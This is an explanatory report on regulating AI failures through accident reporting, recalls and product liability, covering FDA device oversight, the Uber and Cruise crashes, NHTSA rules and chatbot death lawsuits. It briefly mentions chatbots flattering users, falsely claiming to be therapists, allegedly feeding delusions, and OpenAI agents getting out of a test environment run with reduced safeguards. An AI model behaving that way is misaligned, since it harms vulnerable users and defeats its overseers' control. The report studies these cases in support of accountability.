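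Many events never reach the database. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were the least likely to be reported. Congress imposed reporting duties on hospitals in 1990, so the figure is out of date, but newer studies have found other faults in reporting. Lalani and colleagues (2021) searched the text of reports for signs that a patient had died and estimated that 23% of the reports describing a death were filed under another category. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, about 9% took more than six months, and many of the others lacked a usable date.

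Some AI errors would go unreported even under stricter deadlines. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or perform as intended, but IDx-DR meets its specifications while missing about one in eight patients with the disease. A patient it wrongly clears is told to return in a year, and the clinic has no reason to suspect an error. Doctors' offices, the main market for IDx-DR, have no duty to report an error even if they discover one.

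Reports about AI devices are also hard to interpret. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 of them and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. Babic and colleagues (2025) found that a few products accounted for more than nine in ten reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. The other devices may have been very safe, or their users may not have noticed or reported the mistakes.

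CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. It recommended that an AI incident reporting scheme combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This would help with visible failures, but finding patients whom IDx-DR wrongly cleared would require re-examining a sample of all those it cleared.

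### Recalls of AI devices

A device recall often means a repair or a software correction, and the maker usually starts it voluntarily. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, 108 events were still unresolved.

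Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggested that pressure from investors might be causing hasty launches, and called for more research. The pattern could also arise because large companies sell more devices and have more people looking for faults. The study left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so it probably missed some fixes.

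A second study suggests caution about the link between clinical testing and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. The rate differed more by product type. It was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone programs, so some "AI recalls" may have little to do with AI. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a 39% higher hazard of recall for devices whose records did not show whether a clinical study existed, but the 95% range, from 16% lower to 252% higher, is compatible with no effect.

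In the same data, the reports gave little warning. Only 52 of the 903 devices had a matching entry in MAUDE. Even after also searching safety notices from 18 European countries, Ren and colleagues found nothing about 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some records because they matched them by device and maker names. A mention in both sources was a much stronger signal, since makers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both.

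### Chatbots with no declared medical purpose

Suppose someone photographs a mole and asks an app whether it is cancerous. If the company sells the app as a mole checker, the app is a medical device and the company needs the FDA's permission to sell it. A general-purpose chatbot may answer the same question using the same underlying model without any FDA review, although a wrong answer is just as dangerous to the patient.

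The FDA said in 2024 that general-purpose models are usually not devices, because their developers do not intend them for a specific medical use. A product built on one becomes a device if it analyses a particular patient's details and recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device. The agency also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as medication reminders. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that their makers need not register them.

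Generative AI makes these boundaries hard to apply. The FDA gave the example of an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs, which the agency would not ordinarily regulate. A generative version might also recommend a different treatment, and so function as a medical device even though its maker had not planned it. The agency warned that this uncertainty about what a product will do could make it hard to determine its intended use, and therefore its risk class.

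Companies have a strong incentive to keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Firms concentrate on administrative tasks and wait for someone else to test the rules. Regulating products by their declared purpose can therefore discourage companies from making and testing specific medical claims, while leaving chatbots that make no such claims unregulated.

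The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, ran into the same problem. It first met to discuss generative AI devices in November 2024, and the FDA warned in its background paper for that meeting that nobody could reasonably test every input such a device might receive. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said that this second meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

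Those tools still came up at the meeting. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that nearly a quarter of chatbot users in one study had used one for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that committee members also worried about how easily AI influences people, how to monitor suicidal thoughts and what prolonged use might do. All of these concerns apply to ordinary chatbots, however their developers describe them.

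### The FDA's plans in late 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and it left open whether its ideas would need new legislation. The agency invited comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease would rank lower than one that tells the patient whether to go to hospital. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also noted that a conversation may begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so the same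 product can move into a higher risk category while someone is using it.

The agency is considering a way of testing devices modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of medical knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside a clinic's normal work without letting it affect patients. This approach is sensible because testing every input is impossible. But unlike most doctors, a model may pass an examination and then fail intermittently on easier questions, so the maker would have to repeat the tests and vary the wording.

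The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency offered this exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. It would be a poor exchange if monitoring meant waiting for reports to reach MAUDE. The paper's other suggestions are better, because regular retesting and clinicians' reviews of sampled cases could find mistakes that no user noticed.

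For devices built on another company's model, the FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", through which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. A developer with a large consumer business may see little reason to take part.

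The agency has given several generative products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. They include RecovryAI's application for patients and Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports, which received the status in November. A separate pilot scheme lets some companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

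None of this would bring ordinary chatbots under review. Patient groups want broader oversight, and Public Citizen had already called for stricter rules on generative devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part measure of risk but wants the new framework to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. It warns that badly designed rules could delay useful products and discourage investment.

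### An FDA for AI

Some people want to apply the FDA's approach to AI in general. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged senators in 2023 to require a similar safety review before widespread release. Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argued for the approach in detail in *Safe Before Sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

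The main attraction of requiring approval before sale is that the company has to prove its product is safe. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety and withheld approval. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Kelsey did not know about this danger at first, but she could withhold approval without proving that the drug was harmful. At OpenAI in April 2025, by contrast, the testers' doubts were not enough to stop the launch. A similar burden of proof would have required OpenAI to resolve those doubts first. It would also give developers a reason to pay for trials they might otherwise skip.

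Critics reply that the FDA approves a product for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has none. A regulator could approve particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, and require developers to block the others, but this would be difficult to enforce in an open-ended conversation. The regulator could instead test every powerful model for a few grave dangers that matter regardless of the customer's purpose, such as the ability to break into computer systems. This is more practical, but it would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

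Benefits are also hard to weigh against harms. For IDx-DR, the FDA could compare the eye disease the device finds with the cases it misses, but no common unit exists for weighing a chatbot's help with homework against harm to someone in a mental health crisis. An AI regulator could certify safety alone, as aviation regulators do without asking whether people's journeys are worthwhile. It would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable, and it would set its first limits with much less evidence than aviation regulators, who have decades of flights to draw on.

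The most practical objection to premarket review is probably that it is slow. The FDA's targets allow 90 days of its own working time for a 510(k) application and 180 for a premarket approval that needs no advisory panel, and the total can be much longer if the agency asks for more data. A delay can harm people who would have benefited from the product. A regulator could reduce delays by reviewing only the riskiest AI systems and approving routine changes in advance. But it would be a mistake to copy the 510(k) shortcut, which clears a device based on its similarity to an existing one, because a new model can resemble its predecessor on most tests and still have a serious new fault.

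The FDA's powers begin before a company seeks approval to sell a device. A company generally needs the agency's permission and an ethics committee's approval before it can test a high-risk device on patients. Approval before sale would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but a comparable rule on testing would have required OpenAI to explain, before it ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, what would happen if the agents got out.

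## Self-driving cars: crash reports and software recalls

Arizona did not ask Uber for any such explanation before the company tested self-driving cars on the state's roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Over the next 20 months, people explained the crash in several ways, each calling for a different repair.

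### Why the Uber car did not stop

Some people immediately blamed Uber, as Smart Cities Dive later recalled, but early findings suggested that Herzberg had been jaywalking. In May, Meyer (2018) relayed a report that the software had detected her but decided that it did not need to react right away. By that account, Uber's engineers had to adjust how the software judged obstacles. Later that month, Fortune (2018) reported that the NTSB, which investigates both road and air crashes, had made a preliminary finding that the car's automatic braking had been switched off.

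The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

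The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber had disabled that system during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

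The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and that Uber had not dealt with this risk. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one in autumn 2017. Supervisors rarely checked the cameras that filmed operators, although they had caught 18 people breaking the rule against phones in less than a year. Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to correct the machine's errors without making sure that the person could or would do so.

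After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and allow for jaywalking. In a simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking on, restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It set up a safety department, which it had lacked. The NTSB recommended that Arizona approve a company's risk-management plan before allowing it to test, and that the federal road-safety regulator require and evaluate safety assessments from every company testing such cars.

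The software repair would have prevented this death. But an unfinished system will have other faults, and a lone operator could still have been looking at a phone when the next one occurred. The changes in supervision were therefore at least as important. Uber told the NTSB that having one operator per car had allowed it to run more test cars, which gives some support to the structural explanation of the crash. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

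### Who must report a crash

In June 2021 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes. NHTSA said the crash notices it had received until then were limited and inconsistent between manufacturers. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

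The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. The order also covers prototypes, so Uber would have had to report the Tempe crash.

The current rules, from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), apply if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company is therefore not exempt from reporting just because the system handed control back right before the impact.

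| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, if it exceeds $1,000 or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

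The reporting deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from an unverified complaint or a news story. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The August 2021 amendment changed the filing system, and the 2023 amendment extended the order beyond its original three years. In 2025 the agency lengthened the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from the original 24 hours to five days. It also stopped collecting many reports of minor damage and reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports objected that the government should have been strengthening the programme.

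In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it would leave the order unchanged for now and planned to make it a permanent regulation. By then the order named 106 companies. The agency declined to add near misses because this would increase the burden on industry. If a robotaxi stops inches from a child, the order does not require its operator to report it, although the car's records may show exactly what happened. Uber would not have had to report its operators' use of phones either, though aviation learns a great deal from events like these.

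Some failures do harm without a collision. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that federal regulators asked developers to fix driverless cars that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. A car can delay an ambulance without hitting another vehicle, in which case nobody would have to file a crash report.

### Crashes per mile

NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism". The agency can identify a possible defect from a cluster of similar reports, then demand more information from the company. It says reports on Level 2 systems alone have contributed to numerous investigations.

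The reports can't show which company's cars are safest, because companies do not have to say how far the cars drove. Suppose one company's cars have 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another's have 20 in two million. The first company would report five times as many crashes, but its cars would have two crashes per million miles, compared with ten for the second.

The total numbers of crash reports could be misleading. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, even though far more cars have Level 2. This is probably mainly because companies must report much smaller crashes when the car was driving itself. Driverless cars also tend to record crashes in more detail, whereas a carmaker may never hear about a customer's collision. NHTSA cautions that more than one report can describe the same crash.

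Several people who commented on the order asked NHTSA to collect mileage. NHTSA replied that it had not designed the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that adding mileage would change its focus and increase the work. This is a weak reason for robotaxi companies, which know how far their cars have driven. Waymo, the largest American operator, already publishes its mileage, but a company that publishes voluntarily can choose how to present the comparison.

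Adjusting for mileage alone would not make the comparison fair, since a million miles on an empty suburban road are easier than a million in central San Francisco. Measuring rare harms also takes a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. That figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Minor crashes are more common, so they allow useful comparisons much sooner.

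The government may eventually collect better evidence. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a plan for repeatable driving tests and measures to predict and track safety.

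### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

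Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of both its first report to NHTSA and the fuller report due ten days after the crash. Staff also showed officials a video of the crash, but Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some meetings and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video.

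On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that with the old software a similar crash would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a human driver, so it could easily have tested them for years without seeing this failure.

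The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a criminal fine of $500,000 under an agreement in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension probably did more damage than the fines. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

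Because of the reporting order, NHTSA heard about the crash promptly and could punish Cruise for the omission. But the order could not ensure that the report was complete, because Cruise wrote the description itself. The video was harder to dispute than a written description. In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of crash reports, partly because it would delay them, and noted that it also looks at police reports, news stories and complaints. NHTSA could avoid the delay by keeping the five-day deadline and requiring companies to send the video and vehicle logs afterwards, at least when someone is hurt.

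NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, which followed a scandal, also required the company to report its mileage. The agency still does not require this exposure data from other companies.

### Recalling a car without moving it

When an American manufacturer identifies a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. It must describe the defect, say how many vehicles may have it and repair them free of charge. The law calls this a recall even if the repair is an over-the-air software update, which the car downloads without visiting a garage. NHTSA keeps a public record of the recall either way.

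In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because their software could let them drive past a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. American drivers must generally wait for such a bus because children may be crossing the road. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, before it filed the recall.

After the update, the school district in Austin, Texas, continued to record Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. An over-the-air recall can reach every car and still fail if the engineers have misunderstood the fault or fixed it in only some of the situations where it occurs. NHTSA can check whether a recall worked. In April 2024, it began investigating an update to the driver-assistance software in about two million Teslas because crashes had continued.

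The crash-reporting order would not have exposed the school-bus defect, since the cars had not hit anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. Cameras on Austin's school buses then provided evidence that Waymo did not control.

### Why cars suit the accident reading

Treating AI failures as accidents suits self-driving cars better than any other major use of AI. Investigators traced the Uber car's failure to particular design decisions without supposing that the car had acquired an aim of its own, and Uber's engineers could replay the moments before the crash in a simulation to see whether a repair worked. Such explanations and tests would be less convincing for OpenAI's agents, whose conduct at Hugging Face seems to have come partly from what they had learned in training.

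It also helps that the car has one task. Uber's software operated only on roads the company had mapped, and Uber limited tests to 45 mph and excluded heavy rain and snow. A regulator can define a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, and people will usually agree on whether one occurred. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one task in this way. When it gives someone bad advice, the person may act on it weeks later, and it may be impossible to establish how much the advice contributed to what happened.

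Regulators can use miles driven as a rough measure of exposure and compare self-driving cars with human drivers. A chatbot's developer would have to count conversations by subject, because an average over all of them can hide the dangerous ones. There is also no comparable record of human advisers to use as a benchmark.

NHTSA can also order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to start one, and California can take away a robotaxi company's permit. No American agency has equivalent powers over general-purpose models as a class. A developer can usually decide for itself whether a fault warrants an update, and it does not have to file a public description of the defect.

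Some narrower AI products could be measured more like self-driving cars. The seller of the mail-order firm's database agent could record how many jobs the agent did with permission to delete data, and how often it deleted records nobody had asked it to remove. Customers could then compare it with other agents doing the same work, if every seller counted deletions the same way.

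## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths and the law of defective products

Since October 2024, American families have sued for damages over deaths that they believe chatbots helped to cause. Regulators can compare self-driving cars by their safety record per mile, but a court hearing one of these claims has to decide what caused one person's death. Most of the families rely on product liability, so they have to show that the chatbot had a defect in the legal sense.

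### What counts as a defect

American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. A design defect affects every unit, as when a company fits all its heaters with a switch that a toddler can turn on. A product has a warning defect when the maker failed to warn people of a danger they were unlikely to know about.

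Manufacturing defects are usually the easiest to prove, because the injured person can compare the faulty unit with a sound one. This category rarely fits a hosted chatbot, because its users share the same model. A bad answer comes from the same weights as the good ones, so the fault lies in how the developer designed and trained the model. The chatbot suits therefore concentrate on design and warnings, though a lawyer might argue that an answer that breaks the developer's published rules is a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle.

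Courts use two main tests for a defective design, and the choice varies by state. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. A jury doesn't need an expert to decide that a car's brakes should work at low speed. People's expectations of a chatbot are much less settled, and a notice that it can make mistakes may lower them.

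Under the risk-utility test, the jury asks whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, and weighs the cost of that design against the harm it would have avoided. Suppose a chatbot company could pay trained staff $30 million a year to take over conversations in which a user seems to be in danger, and needless interruptions would cost users the equivalent of another $10 million. If the safeguard would prevent eight deaths or serious injuries a year, and the jury values each at $10 million, it would avoid $80 million of harm for $40 million, so the design without it is defective. If it would prevent only three, it would avoid $30 million of harm, and the company could reasonably leave it out.

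Juries seldom make this calculation explicitly. The result depends heavily on how many injuries the safeguard would prevent, and the company holds most of the evidence about that. California therefore shifts the burden of proof. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A test based on what a reasonable maker would have done is close to negligence, even though lawyers call this branch of the law strict liability. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the test may also suit language models badly, because nobody can trace an answer to particular programming. This objection is serious if the proposed alternative design is a better-trained model, but less so if it is an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations, since an engineer can add either without knowing why the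 model answers as it does.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. The main ruling in the case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The company had asked the court to dismiss the suit before trial, so the judge had to treat Garcia's allegations as true.

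Garcia alleged that her son Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when the company rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. The characters imitated stuttering and typing, and many claimed to be real people. One presented itself as a licensed therapist. Some of his conversations with them were sexual, and some touched on suicide. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media.

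Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. This history supported Garcia's claim that the defendants knew the risks.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that its chatbots' words were protected speech. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and one court had declined to apply strict liability to the text of the game Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a lawsuit by a person hit by a Lyft driver, who claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

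On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI counted as a product where Garcia complained of faults in the app itself, but not where she objected to the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could therefore pursue her complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and imitated human mannerisms. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

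The distinction between design and content is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is part of the app's design whatever the characters talk about. It is harder to apply to a character's claim to be human, which reaches the user only as words. Training shapes nearly everything a general-purpose chatbot writes, so an injured user can call a harmful answer bad design and the developer can call it expression.

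The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits might eventually overrun the AI industry. Higher courts have not settled the matter. The defendants asked to appeal early, but the request failed, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

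The parties settled in January 2026, before any jury had weighed the evidence. ABC17 News reported that the agreement covered Google and the founders, that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit, leaving 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

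### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had died that April, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm without ending the conversations. They also say the company cut its safety testing short to launch GPT-4o ahead of a rival. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that their strict-liability claim rests on what an ordinary customer would expect.

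OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it. Misuse is a weak defence when the maker could have foreseen it, and OpenAI could have foreseen that unhappy teenagers would confide in a chatbot. Adam's earlier history is a stronger defence because it bears on whether the chatbot caused his death.

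The Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought Raine and 11 other suits together in February. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The families who requested it said ChatGPT made users dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating empathy, agreeing too readily, prolonging conversations and being available at any hour. Some of these features also make a chatbot useful, so a jury applying the risk-utility test would have to decide how much of that usefulness a safer version would lose.

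The cases have moved slowly. The February order paused them until a judge took charge of the whole group, and in August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more families or individuals sued in October. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to the broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026). By then, the court had still not decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

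State governments have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. The main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which may make these cases easier to win. However, the money may go to the state and leave a bereaved family with nothing.

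### Europe's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some of the questions that American judges are deciding case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or on the company's servers. It also counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. But it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and a developer may argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. European courts could therefore have to decide, as Conway did, whether a claim concerns a defect in the software or the content of its answers.

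A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is for, and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A maker remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply with that order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity would still make proof excessively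 difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

Under these rules, a European family in a case like Raine could ask for the company's safety tests and its records of flagged messages. If the company withheld them, it would have to prove that the chatbot was not defective. American plaintiffs can already demand documents through pre-trial discovery, so the rules change more for Europeans, whose national courts have often given claimants much less access.

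The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 law continues to govern earlier products, but a chatbot that a company substantially modifies after the 2026 date counts as new. Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Governments often miss such deadlines. If one does, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

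### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in many of these cases. People who die by suicide have often been in distress for a long time, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for the death. A complete record of the conversations is better evidence than courts have in most suicide cases. Engineers can also rerun the model with a safeguard in place to see how it might have responded, but this can't show whether the person would have survived.

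Statistics alone do not solve the problem of proving that a chatbot harmed a particular user. Suppose that 100 of a million users would have a serious mental-health crisis without the chatbot, and a badly designed chatbot raises the number to 140. The chatbot has caused 40 of the 140 crises, or 29%. A claimant in an ordinary civil case must show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all 140 people would lose, including the 40 whom the chatbot harmed. The company would pay nothing for the extra crises unless claimants could use their conversations to show that the chatbot had harmed them.

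The link between a chatbot and a death can be even weaker when another person commits the crime. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI in April. They claim that the company flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and never told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). They also call ChatGPT a defective product because it did not challenge the shooter. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported 30 further complaints from people at the school, including students, teachers and a principal.

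These claimants need not have bought or used ChatGPT, because strict liability in many states protects foreseeable bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes. But the pedestrian's case doesn't depend on whether the carmaker could have predicted a crime. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That argument would be harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI had flagged the account.

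Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. His estate sued over the death of a user, and his mother's estate sued separately over the death of a third party. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. According to Courthouse News, the ruling decided only whether that suit could run alongside the one in state court, not whether ChatGPT was defective.

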